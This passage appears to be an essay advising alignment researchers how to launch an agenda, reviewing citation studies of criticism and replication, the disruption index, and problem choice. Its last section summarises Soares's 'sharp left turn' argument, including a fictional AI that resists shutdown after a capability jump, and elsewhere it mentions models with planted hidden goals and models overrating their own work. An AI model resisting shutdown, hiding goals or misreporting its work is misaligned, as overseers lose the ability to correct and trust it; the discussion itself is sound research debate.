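The effect on the original papers is harder to judge. In 46 of the 56 debates, the original's yearly citations were higher after the comment than before. Ankel-Peters and colleagues assessed the effect mainly by looking at the graphs, because they were interested in a collapse in citations, not a dip. When they fitted trend lines to the 40 papers with enough data, they found a significant break in the trend for 23, although citations were clearly falling for only five. That could be a weak effect of the comments or what happens to most papers as they age. Coupé and Reed, in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, accounted for ageing by matching 204 replicated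 economics studies to others with similar citation histories. They found no evidence that a negative replication reduced a study's citations.

One reason may be that the disputes didn't look settled. Original authors had replied to 37 of the comments, and when Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed both sides, the two sides often disagreed drastically about how much of the original contribution survived. The three economists, who had no stake in the debates, admitted they were often confused too. Someone who needs a reference for one sentence of an introduction is unlikely to work through such an exchange.

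Comments have also become rarer, falling from over 10% of the journal's papers in the 1980s to 2–3% in recent years. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, believes that universities give comments less credit than other publications when deciding on tenure. Another former editor, Robert Moffitt, suspects that many economists prefer to write a new paper that also criticises the old one. If so, the best critics may have stopped writing comments, and studies of comments would underestimate what good criticism can do.

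### The collapse of all fisheries by 2048

The most lopsided figures come from a 2011 study by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn of seven fisheries papers in *Nature* and *Science* and 24 rebuttals. The originals received 2,982 citations and the rebuttals 323, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). On average, an original received 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal. Citations of the originals did not decline after the rebuttals appeared, and only about 5% of them were critical. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, the researchers had to add a category for papers that cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the original.

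Rebuttals did better in less prestigious journals. Those journals reach more of the people working on the problem and allow more space. Rebuttals there averaged 7.2 pages, compared with 1.7 in *Nature* and *Science*. There are too few papers to tell whether the readership or the length mattered more.

People kept citing these seven papers after the rebuttals came out, so the rebuttals' low citation counts can't be due to people forgetting the originals. A reader of the blog had suggested this more hopeful explanation, saying that in the reader's own field, people forget a paper after a convincing rebuttal and so have no reason to cite either. That may happen in some places.

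Branch later looked at what those citations were for in one case, a 2006 paper by Boris Worm and colleagues. The paper was mostly about how the loss of marine species affects what people get from the oceans. It also projected that every fishery then in use would collapse by 2048, and the press release put this in the headline. Ten rebuttals followed, including three by Hilborn. Other papers kept citing it, but Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, found that only 11% of 664 citing papers mentioned the projection. Worm's co-authors mentioned it in 1 of the 55 papers in which they cited the work. Single-author papers mentioned it 28% of the time, and papers with ten or more authors 2% of the time.

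Branch concludes that people who knew about the controversy stopped repeating the projection while citing the rest of the paper. This is plausible, though ecologists may have ignored the projection because they were more interested in the biodiversity results. Branch was also one of the critics, with a 2008 article, *Not all fisheries will be collapsed in 2048*. Still, someone who only counted citations of the 2006 paper would have concluded that the rebuttals made no difference, and would have missed the collaboration that followed. After meeting for a radio interview, Worm and Hilborn decided that a public fight was helping nobody and recruited about twenty other scientists for a joint project. Together they published a new assessment of the world's fisheries in 2009.

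### Criticism in passing

Most scientific criticism takes up a sentence or two in a paper about something else. In *The incidence and role of negative citations in science* (2015), Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl looked for such sentences in 15,731 articles from the *Journal of Immunology*. Immunologists labelled 15,000 citations by hand, and a program trained on those labels classed 2.4% of all 762,355 citations as negative. About 7% of the cited papers received at least one negative citation.

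"Negative" covers even mild remarks, such as a note that a paper's results differ from an earlier group's. About 84% of the negative citations appeared in the results and discussion sections, compared with 42% of the others, which suggests that critics mainly disputed findings rather than theories or methods. Critics may also have challenged theories more politely, in ways the program missed. Catalini and colleagues compared the wording across sections and found no sign of this, but they had trained the program only on criticism that the immunologists had spotted.

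As with the letters, the targets were more prominent than average. Critics tended to be socially close to the people they criticised, often as former co-authors or co-authors of co-authors, but to work more than 150 miles away. This may be because people who work near each other prefer to raise objections in person.

The team then matched 7,741 of the criticised papers with others of similar age and citation history. The two groups fared about equally until eight or more years after the first negative citation, when a small gap opened. Most current alignment research agendas are less than eight years old.

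Papers that contained at least one negative citation later received about as many citations as papers that contained none, so being critical did not seem to hurt the critics. This is mildly reassuring for someone who wants to include some criticism in a paper that has its own results, but it doesn't apply to papers that contain only criticism.

Natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, is closer to alignment research than immunology is. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied 1,746 papers from the field's main conferences in 2025 and classed 19% of the citations as "contrasting". This is much higher than 2.4% partly because it includes any rival method that the new paper claims to beat. The works cited this way were newer and less well known than those cited in support, with an average of 322 citations against 583. So the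 rule that criticism goes to prominent work may apply less to AI, where a paper often has to show that it improves on last year's method, regardless of who wrote it.

The same team blanked out the citation sentences and asked six language models to fill them in. The models wrote contrasting sentences only 11–17% of the time. When the human author had been critical, the models replaced the criticism with an endorsement in 12–31% of cases. The tested models had only the neighbouring sentences and a few details about the paper, and newer models have since replaced them. But if researchers let models draft their literature reviews, those reviews may repeat even fewer criticisms.

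### Failed replications

A failed replication is among the clearest criticisms of a single finding. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in work published in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations by 5–9% compared with successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original also cited the replication attempt. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister) examined 95 replications from the same project and also found little evidence that citation patterns changed.

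That project reported on about a hundred studies at once, so a reader could easily know about it without remembering which ones had failed. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke and colleagues chose four findings for which this excuse is weaker, because several laboratories had jointly repeated each well-known experiment and strongly contradicted it. Most later articles citing the originals still didn't cite the replication. Among those that cited the replication but still cited the original favourably, about half explicitly defended the original. The other half apparently knew of the contrary evidence and gave no reason for setting it aside.

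The clearest sign of an effect comes from a larger sample of 228 papers that failed to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, compared each paper's citations before and after the failure. They estimated that an average paper received about 21 citations a year after the failure, 14% fewer than the roughly 24 it would have received otherwise. The gap widened each year. Connor told Times Higher Education that news of a failed replication probably spreads and changes what people do gradually.

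These results are less contradictory than they look. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 100 failed replications to detect the immediate drop reliably. Von Hippel had 98 replications in total, including successful ones, and so could easily have missed a real effect of 5–9%.

Each design has a weakness. Von Hippel compared failures with successes, but Coupé and Reed, in *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, point out that papers that fail to replicate were already on a different citation trend before anyone tested them. Clark and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each paper only with its own past, but that left them without a control group at a time when psychologists were losing confidence in many older methods. They acknowledge that this general loss of confidence may account for some of the 14%.

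Whether people change their minds also depends on where the criticism appears and how the original authors respond. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, Eriksson and Simpson (2013) measured belief directly in three experiments. Belief in a finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, or when the original authors conceded that they had been wrong, and a critic has little control over either.

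### Criticising more than one paper

Few studies have looked at criticism of a practice or a whole line of research, which is what a critique of an alignment agenda would be. One concerns the mistake, in neuroscience, of concluding that two effects differ because only one of them is statistically significant. Suppose one experiment finds an effect of 25, give or take 10, and another finds 10, give or take 10. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 15, give or take about 14, which could easily be chance. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues reported that 79 of 157 neuroscience papers they had checked made this mistake.

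Cor and Sood (2022), in *Significant Error*, found that the 79 papers did not lose citations afterwards. For the first two years, they gained about three more citations per year than papers without the mistake. In a random sample of about 100 citing articles, Cor and Sood found only one that noted a problem. This is a discouraging sign of how often readers check old papers for errors. But criticism of a common mistake is mainly meant to stop people from making it again, and Cor and Sood didn't look at whether new papers got the statistics right.

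Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* describes research which found that after a paper was retracted, other papers on similar topics also lost citations, although nobody had accused them of anything. The loss was greatest when the retraction cast doubt on the findings themselves. The Scientist reports that the researchers guessed scientists were wary of building on bad results or of being linked to a dubious area.

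Even retracting a paper doesn't always reduce its citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* covers a 2026 preprint on 172 papers by one nutrition researcher, some retracted and others carrying warnings. Neither the retractions nor the warnings had much effect on citations. However, the notices came an average of five years after publication, around when citations of these papers usually peaked anyway, so quicker notices might have had more effect. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found that citations of retracted papers with heavy news coverage rose after the retraction. Some of those extra citations may have been critical, which a simple citation count wouldn't show.

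One case does involve an entire research programme. In the 1960s, some chemists believed they had discovered polywater, a thick new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. The economist Arthur Diamond compared scientists who had written about polywater with others who hadn't. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, those who had written about it received fewer citations later in their careers, whether they had argued for or against it. Diamond put the lifetime cost at roughly $13,000 to $19,000. The blogger doubted that arguing against polywater had caused any losses, and scientists drawn to a fashionable controversy may well have already differed from their colleagues.

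The retraction and polywater studies suggest a risk for critics who work close to their targets. Someone who persuades newcomers that sparse autoencoders are a dead end may put some of them off interpretability, including the method the critic wants them to try. Nobody has measured this in alignment, and a critique of a method carries much less stigma than a retraction for fraud.

### From papers to agendas

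For a proposer, the main problem with this evidence is that citations are a poor guide to what people believe. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes a conversation its author had with a PhD supervisor around 2006 about a famous experiment, which had supposedly shown that making people think about old age caused them to walk more slowly. Researchers already knew through informal channels that certain well-known findings didn't replicate, but the papers stayed highly cited, and publishing a failed replication felt practically impossible. A student with a well-connected supervisor could have avoided those topics for years before a published criticism appeared.

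Citations are an even worse guide to what people choose to work on. Suppose ten people are building probes for hidden goals, and a critique persuades six of them to stop. Those six may keep citing the original probing paper, as background or as an example of what went wrong. Because the field is growing, the paper's citations could even rise while most people left the agenda. Citations can also fall while people still use the paper's method, because everyone takes it for granted.

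Ankel-Peters and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologists David Peterson and Aaron Panofsky. In formal self-correction, somebody publishes a diagnosis of the error and the record changes. In organic self-correction, researchers quietly drop whatever isn't useful, mostly after private conversations. Citation studies are good at detecting when formal correction fails, but organic correction would appear in them only as a slow decline, which is roughly what Clark and colleagues found in psychology. Ankel-Peters and colleagues note, however, that several heavily criticised economics papers have kept their influence for years, so organic correction can't be relied on either.

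Criticism may have more effect before publication, when authors can still change the paper and have a strong reason to answer. *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* (2026) reports that papers with harsher reviews later had more impact. Reviewers commented most often on presentation, but their more consequential comments concerned the central claims. Authors tended to respond to those by clarifying, partly conceding or arguing back. The data cover only papers that journals accepted, and more ambitious work may have drawn the harsher reviews.

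Reviewing also makes people aware of research they might have missed. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) found that people invited to review a manuscript later cited its corresponding author 12–14% more than a comparison group did, which is only about one extra citation a year for every 500 people invited. Getting a critique in front of the right readers probably helps, but only a little by itself.

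Criticism could be more effective in alignment than in these fields. Much of the discussion happens on forums where objections appear directly beneath the post, which is closer to the favourable condition in Eriksson and Simpson's experiments than a letter published months later. The field is also small enough that most people working on a method could hear about a serious objection within weeks. But many alignment papers also circulate as preprints and conference papers, and people who read those versions won't see the forum thread.

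Funding is more concentrated as well. A critique that persuades one grant-maker at Coefficient Giving could end several projects without affecting any citations, and one that persuades a fellowship mentor could change what next year's students work on. These routes may well matter more than the published literature, but none of the citation studies measured them, so a proposer who counts on them is guessing that they work.

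With those reservations, the evidence supports fairly low expectations of published criticism. Critics in most of these fields aimed at prominent work, and the people who noticed were more often specialists, who may have years invested in the method under attack. Even the largest estimate of the damage from a failed replication is 14%, so most of the audience stays. If a method with fifty outside users lost the same proportion after a critique, seven people would leave. That is a lot in a field where five outsiders would be a respectable start for a new agenda, but they would probably leave over several years and might not join the new agenda.

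## Choosing a first result that others will use

A proposer who opens with constructive work still has to choose what to produce. Suppose they want more people to work on detecting hidden goals in models. They could release a probe with its code (a method), report that safety training failed to remove a planted goal from eight of ten test models (an empirical result), explain why training produces hidden goals (a theory), or publish twenty unanswered questions about detecting them (a list of problems).

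Nobody seems to have compared these openings in alignment. The closest evidence comes from studies that sort published papers by type and look at how later papers cite them. Citations are a poor guide to what people work on, but the best-known measure in these studies is a little more informative than a simple count because it also depends on what else the later papers cite.

### The disruption index

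Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the disruption index in 2017 to study patents, and others soon applied it to scientific papers. It counts three groups of later papers:

- *a* is the number that cite the new work but none of its references.
- *b* is the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its references.
- *c* is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the new work.

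The index is D = (a − b)/(a + b + c), which runs from −1 to 1. If a is 60, b is 20 and c is 20, then D = (60 − 20)/100 = 0.4. Three-quarters of the papers that cite the new work cite none of its references, so the new work counts as "disruptive". If a is 20, b is 60 and c is still 20, then D is −0.4 and the work counts as "consolidating", because most papers that cite it also cite its predecessors.

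In both cases 80 papers cite the new work, so a proposer who only wants uptake has no reason to prefer 0.4 to −0.4. A high score doesn't require many citations either. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can score 0.33 from only three later papers, since (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The index is about replacement, which matters much more to someone who wants people to switch from an existing method than to someone starting work on a problem that nobody has tried.

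### Methods, theories and findings

In *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?*, Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023) studied short essays that scientists had written about their own most-cited papers. They used keywords in the essays to determine whether each of 2,540 papers had contributed a new method, theory or result. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so. New results had no robust effect, which surprised the researchers.

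Their explanation is that people apply methods to problems the inventors never thought of, usually without changing the methods much. Someone can train a probe for hidden goals without a view on why models develop them. A theory of hidden goals, however, would compete with other theories, and anyone who discussed it would probably cite the others too.

*Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger scale. It computed D for 41 million papers and used a language model to label the most-cited ones as theories, methods or findings. Methods scored 0.032 on average and theories 0.013. Both averages are close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was about five percentile points after adjusting for field, decade and team size.

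Methods also go out of date faster than theories. The same team listed the 5,000 most-cited methods and the 5,000 most-cited theories at ten-year intervals and compared each list with the one before. Judging by the overlap scores, about 77% of the theories on the 2024 list had been there a decade earlier, compared with about 63% of the methods. A proposer who opens with a method may therefore replace an existing tool fairly quickly, then lose users to a newer one in the same way.

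A large gap in this evidence is that both studies left out methods that failed to attract users. Leahey and colleagues studied papers famous enough for their authors to be asked for an essay, and Li and colleagues compared methods with theories only among papers with at least 500 citations. The studies show that successful methods replace their predecessors more often than successful theories do, but they don't show that a new method is more likely to succeed than a new theory. I expect that it is, based on case studies of how scientists choose problems.

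The weak showing of empirical results may matter less in alignment than it seems, because producing a result can also produce a tool. For example, to report that safety training left a planted goal in place in eight of ten models, researchers have to build ten models with planted goals. If they release the models, other people can try their own detection methods on them. Readers can do little with the eight-in-ten figure alone except cite it.

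### Working on a rival's problem

A new work usually cites one reference that is far more famous than the rest. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, showed that the disruption index, D, mostly reflects whether the new work displaces that reference. Li and colleagues then used a language model to compare titles and abstracts for 24,777 highly cited papers with a positive D, to test whether papers that displace their most-cited reference tend to share its topic. Papers with a higher D were closer in topic to the work they displaced. Moving from the bottom of the D range to the top was associated with a rise of 65 percentile points in similarity, or 29 after adjusting for factors such as field, age and the citation counts of the two papers.

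One of their examples is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which displaced an older design called long short-term memory. The older network has to process a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words at once during training and so makes better use of modern chips. A much humbler example is a standard procedure for identifying the chemicals in lichens, published in 1970 with data on 104 of them. An improved version came out in 1972 with data on 220 compounds, and it scored 0.31, which puts it in the top 1% of all 41 million papers.

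Papers that combined ideas from distant areas usually applied a well-known idea to a new topic while it stayed in use on the old one, and their disruption scores were lower. The authors compare this to a microwave with a built-in television, which might be novel, but nobody would throw out their microwave or their television because of it.

So someone who wants to replace an established method has some reason to work on exactly the problem it solves. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the most *consolidating* papers were also very close in topic to their most-cited reference. A high similarity score therefore doesn't indicate whether a paper will displace a rival or strengthen it.

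None of this shows that criticising the rival helps. The researchers compared topics and citations, and didn't record whether a paper criticised anyone. The introduction to the 2017 transformer paper includes a few sentences on the drawbacks of processing words in order. Nearly all the rest of the paper describes the new design and reports how well it translated, on tests that people working on the older networks already used. The lichen chemists presumably had no objection to the 1970 procedure.

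For the hidden-goal probe, this suggests running it on the same test models as the established approach and reporting the same measure of success. For example, reverse-engineering a network might find the planted goal in seven out of ten models and take a month, while the probe finds it in as many models in an afternoon. Users of the slower method could then see what they would gain by switching, and the proposer would hardly need to argue that the slower method is bad.

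### Disputes about the index

Several researchers think D doesn't measure anything important. If they are right, the findings about methods and close rivals are much less interesting, so their objections are worth going through.

One is technical. Huang and Xie (2026) show in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that D falls automatically as a paper's reference list gets longer. Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 had also cited a popular textbook, with no change to the work itself. If 30 of the 60 papers in group *a* cite the textbook, they move to group *b*, and D drops to (30 − 50)/100 = −0.2. If none of the 60 cite it but 900 unrelated papers do, *c* rises from 20 to 920 and D drops to 40/1,000 = 0.04.

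This overturned, or at least seriously weakened, a famous 2019 result that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. Large teams cite more references, and when Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from their papers until all team sizes had lists of similar length, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. Defenders of the 2019 result say it holds after adjusting for reference length. Even so, two people launching an alignment agenda should probably not rely on it as evidence that being a small team will help them.

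The same problem may affect some of the findings above. Li and colleagues adjusted the comparison of methods and theories for field, decade and team size, but not for the number of references. If theorists cite more, part of the gap is an artefact. Li and colleagues also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the later journal article, and found that D fell when the authors added more unusual references. In the pair they describe, the list grew from 11 references to 47, which would tend to lower D whatever the new references were.

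Another objection is that D doesn't pick out work that experts admire. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) calculated how often a randomly chosen paper associated with the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award or one of three other honours would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. D averaged 47%, where chance would give 50%, and citation counts averaged 95%. D did somewhat better for the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, at 63%, but that figure is based on 35 papers, and citation counts still did better.

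Scientists' opinions of their own work don't match the index either. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, used a survey in which researchers in Norway rated some of their own papers. The papers they called groundbreaking scored slightly lower on the index than the rest. Larrègue and Gingras re-plotted the data from a recent study that compared countries and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of disruptive papers. They suspect that the index reflects local citing habits, such as citing national work instead of the international literature.

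In favour of the index, Li and colleagues report that when 20 scientists named papers that had either disrupted or consolidated their fields, D distinguished the two groups well, scoring 83% on the same kind of test. This is compatible with the poor result for prizes. The scientists were naming two kinds of well-known paper, and had been told that "disruptive" meant a significant departure from earlier work. In the prize test, D had to rank the winning papers above millions of obscure ones, many of which score highly only because they cite very little. D may therefore be decent at separating replacement from consolidation among papers that people use, but useless for finding those papers.

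(There is a separate argument about whether science as a whole has become less disruptive. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the decline against critics who blamed it on works with no recorded references, and notes that the critics' own data included Dr. Seuss and the Captain Underpants books. Whoever is right, it has little bearing on what one group should publish first.)

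Good work also usually succeeds without replacing what came before. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 papers behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year. In 77%, the researchers answered a known question and their answer fitted existing theory. Only 11% went against the literature. Improving an established alignment method is therefore an ambitious enough goal for a first result.

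### Unusual ideas and slow recognition

Some agendas can't start close to a rival because their main idea comes from another field, such as physics or economics. In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues studied this kind of novelty by measuring how unusual each pair of journals was in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. Papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, at about twice the average rate. A new agenda could follow this pattern by, for example, applying a measure from physics to a model that alignment researchers already study, using a test they already trust.

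*Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) used a stricter definition, counting a paper as novel only if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A paper scored higher if those journals had little in common. Nearly nine in ten papers published in 2001 had no new pairs. The team compared these papers with the most novel 1% in each field and followed both groups for 14 years.

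The highly novel papers were riskier than ordinary ones. Their odds of ending up in the most-cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle, were 17% higher, and so were their odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 40% higher. But over the first couple of years they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and they only pulled ahead from the fourth year. One of the team's examples is a 2004 paper on combining an electron microscope with a tiny slicing machine to photograph brain tissue layer by layer. The paper later became important for mapping connections between neurons, but it didn't enter the most-cited 1% of biology papers until 2012.

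The extra citations also came from other fields. Highly novel papers were no more likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% for citations from their own field, but their odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields were 62% higher. If neuroscientists adopt an alignment researcher's new way of analysing networks, that is real uptake, but it may not lead anyone to look for hidden goals.

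I'm unsure how well these delays apply to alignment research. A journal article from 2001 might take a year to appear in print, whereas alignment researchers post their work online the day they finish it. Still, grants and fellowships often last a year or less, so a funder who judges an unusual agenda by its early citations could easily drop it too soon. The proposer can ask to be judged on an earlier sign of use, such as whether three people outside the group have run the code on their own models.

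### A list of problems

The evidence on problem lists is the thinnest. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study I know of. It identifies papers that reveal a gap between existing ideas. The researchers mapped scientific concepts, linking two when a paper first used them together. Sometimes a new link connects the two ends of an existing chain of concepts, forming a loop with an unexplored gap in the middle.

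For example, in 1994 Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a small case of a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point on a map once. Earlier papers had linked computing with DNA data to this puzzle through a chain of work on DNA sequencing, image processing and electronic logic circuits. Adleman's result linked the two ends directly, which raised the obvious question of whether DNA could also imitate the logic circuits in between. Other researchers took up that question within about two years.

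Fewer than 1% of papers opened a gap like this. These papers received fewer citations in the first five years than papers that made a new link without opening a gap, but more over twenty years. They also tended to be both unusual and disruptive, two qualities that don't normally go together.

This is encouraging for people who want to point others towards new questions, but Adleman raised new questions by solving a puzzle, not by publishing a list of them. The other three cases that Kedrick and colleagues describe in detail are a new material (carbon nanotubes), a new microscope and a large collection of sentences with their grammar marked up. In each case, researchers got something they could use as well as a gap to fill.

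Readers of a bare list also have to trust the author's judgement. When David Hilbert presented a list of unsolved problems in 1900, mathematicians had good reason to think he could tell a deep problem from a hopeless one. A newcomer to alignment hasn't earned that trust. The simplest remedy is to solve the easiest problem and publish the solution with the list, so that readers can see what an answer looks like and roughly how long it took to find.

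### Doable problems

The sociologist Joan Fujimura came at the question from the other direction, by watching how cancer researchers decided what to work on. In *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research*, published in 1987, she argued that scientists choose problems they can actually carry out, and that this depends on more than the difficulty of the science. The work has to fit together at three levels:

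- The *experiment* is a set of tasks that somebody must know how to do.
- The *laboratory* has a limited number of people, machines and months, and other projects that need them.
- The wider *social world* includes the funders, journals, employers and colleagues who have to want the result.

Fujimura called this fit "alignment", in a sense unrelated to AI. A problem can fail at any level. For instance, training a probe might be easy, but a research fellow on a three-month placement couldn't do it if it required a cluster of chips that only a large company owns. Or the fellow might have the chips and the time, but no supervisor who would count the result as alignment research.

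A year later, in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, Fujimura tried to explain why so many cancer researchers had moved into molecular biology in the late 1970s and 1980s. Her answer was partly a theory that certain normal genes can turn a cell cancerous when damaged or altered, and partly a set of techniques for cutting, copying and joining DNA. By the early 1980s, suppliers sold the enzymes ready-made and manuals gave the procedures step by step, so laboratories that hadn't helped invent the techniques could learn them.

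The theory and the techniques would each have been less attractive alone. Together they gave researchers a reason to look at particular genes and work they could start right away. Fujimura calls this combination a standardised package. The theory was also loose enough to include people who already had their own theories. Researchers who studied viruses, chemicals or radiation could all treat the genes as the place where their favourite cause did its damage, so they could join without admitting that they had been wrong.

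I find this account more useful for someone launching an agenda than the picture of one idea displacing another. Many of the recruits kept their old questions and answered them with new tools. They also committed before anyone had shown that the theory explained most human cancers, which fits Laudan's point that scientists can reasonably pursue a theory they don't yet accept.

Fujimura's account is limited because it is a case study of a bandwagon that succeeded, in cancer research, which had a great deal of public money behind it after 1971. A package with the same qualities might not have spread without that money. Its spread also depends on who hears about it and from whom (see "Finding collaborators and funding"). And a line of work can be easy to join but wrong. A convenient tool can keep hundreds of people working on a mistaken idea, a worry that critics have raised about some interpretability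 tools.

Even so, the idea of a package suggests that the best opening combines a method, a finding, some theory and a short list of questions. For hidden goals, that might be the probe, one result obtained with it, a paragraph on why it ought to work, and three follow-up questions. If time is short, I would cut the theory and the questions before the code. To make the work doable for others, the code should run on a single rented chip, the test models and labelled examples should be free to download, and there should be a baseline score for newcomers to try to beat.

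Whether a project is doable depends on who the proposer wants to work on it. A mathematician doesn't need computing power, and may find a theory with one small theorem and one open conjecture easier to take up than any software. A theory aimed at experimenters needs at least one prediction that they can test in a week or two. For example, before they can test "Training on more varied tasks makes hidden goals more likely", someone has to specify the tasks, the model and how to measure the goal.

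### What AI agents make cheaper

Until recently, the main obstacle to opening with a result was the work needed to get one. AI agents now do much of that work, though they do some parts better than others.

Agents tend to be most useful on tasks with a clear end point. Much of the work on a first result is like this, including training the probe on ten models, repeating the run with different settings, finding out why the code crashes on someone else's machine, and writing the instructions.

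They seem less dependable where no simple test can show whether an answer is good, such as when picking a problem or deciding which of forty graphs to show. Those decisions strongly affect whether anyone will use a first result.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot study used to take eight weeks, with five spent coding and running experiments and three spent choosing the question and checking the answers. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times faster, those five weeks become half a week. The whole study still takes three and a half weeks, so it is only a little over twice as fast. The same limit applies whenever agents speed up only part of the work.

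The case for publishing a critique alone is weaker now that experiments take less work to run. Someone who thinks probes will miss hidden goals in more capable models could once fairly say that they had no engineers to test this. Now they can probably have an AI agent build a small version of the test and find out whether the failure occurs. They still have a good reason to publish only the critique if they lack the computing power for the test or if their claim is about models that don't exist yet.

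They also make a result less impressive. When a working probe took a skilled person two months to build, it was evidence that someone competent had thought the idea worth that much time. If it takes a weekend, readers will see many more probes and learn less from each one. I expect them to pay more attention to results that are still hard to produce, such as a test on models that the proposer didn't build, or a report from an outside group that tried the method and found where it fails. A model may also rate its own work too generously, so a proposer who lets the agent that built the probe evaluate it risks overstating how well it performs.

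Newcomers need precise problems, but AI agents are also best at those. If someone publishes a list of twenty and a reader's agents solve fifteen in a week, the agenda gains fifteen results but perhaps nobody who cares about it. A proposer who wants colleagues could run agents on the list before publishing it, include the problems they solve as worked examples, and leave open the ones where somebody has to decide what a good answer would be.

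## How alignment agendas that opened with criticism fared

Someone with no results can still introduce an agenda by arguing that other approaches will fail. Four proposals made between 2022 and 2025 did roughly that, and enough time has passed to see who took them up. All four came from people who already had an audience, so they are weak evidence of how an unknown critic would do.

### MIRI and the sharp left turn

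The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, did constructive work before it turned to criticism. It published a technical agenda in 2014 and began a different line of research in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that the 2017 research had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. MIRI's leaders spent much of the next two years looking for better plans and writing up their views, including why they expected other people's plans to fail too.

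*AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists forty-three reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's central argument is that people usually master a hard problem by failing and trying again, but nobody gets a second try after a system powerful enough to kill everyone goes wrong. Developers therefore have to train the system where mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where they aren't. Yudkowsky thinks this is possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

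The last seven points of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* are about the AI safety field. He wrote that almost everyone in it works on problems where they can appear to succeed, and that nobody has a plan. He added that reading the list could not make anyone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write such a list unprompted. One reader complained that most people would conclude they should keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution.

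Yudkowsky named few specific approaches. Soares named more of them five weeks later, using his "sharp left turn" argument, which he had published in between.

Soares expects that a developer will eventually train a system that works well on tasks far outside its training, much as humans reached the moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He expects the system's alignment to fail at the same moment. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced hunger and sexual desire because they served that end at the time. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

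Soares argues that skills would carry over even though goals wouldn't, because the world corrects bad reasoning but not bad goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work, so training tends to give systems the same general skills. Nothing comparable pushes them towards what their developers want, since knowing physics helps both a system that wants diamonds and one that wants human welfare. Competence also works against trained-in restraints, because a system that plans well can see that being shut down would stop it from getting almost anything it wants.

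Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from the game, to leave the Minecraft landscape intact, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities jump, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown.

On this view, good behaviour in today's models is very weak evidence of how later ones will behave. Soares admits this is inconvenient, because people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models that pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't specify the thresholds in advance.

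Quintin Pope, a co-author of shard theory (the next case), attacked the evolutionary evidence in 2023. He argued that for most of human history, nearly everything people learned died with them because genes don't store it, and that human abilities jumped once culture began to pass that learning on. A neural network already keeps what it learns from one training step to the next, so he saw no reason to expect a similar jump. Soares had already partly answered this by suggesting that an AI might make its biggest gains outside training, as humans did through culture and textbooks. That is easier to picture now that AI agents work for days and leave notes for one another. But it would support only the claim about abilities, and the claim that alignment fails at the same time needs its own argument.

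In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the idea easier to examine by dividing it into three claims: that abilities will generalise to many domains at once, that alignment techniques which used to work will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene. Someone can accept the first and doubt the others. Outsiders took up the idea within two months, but they had to separate the claims themselves.

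### A tour of other people's plans

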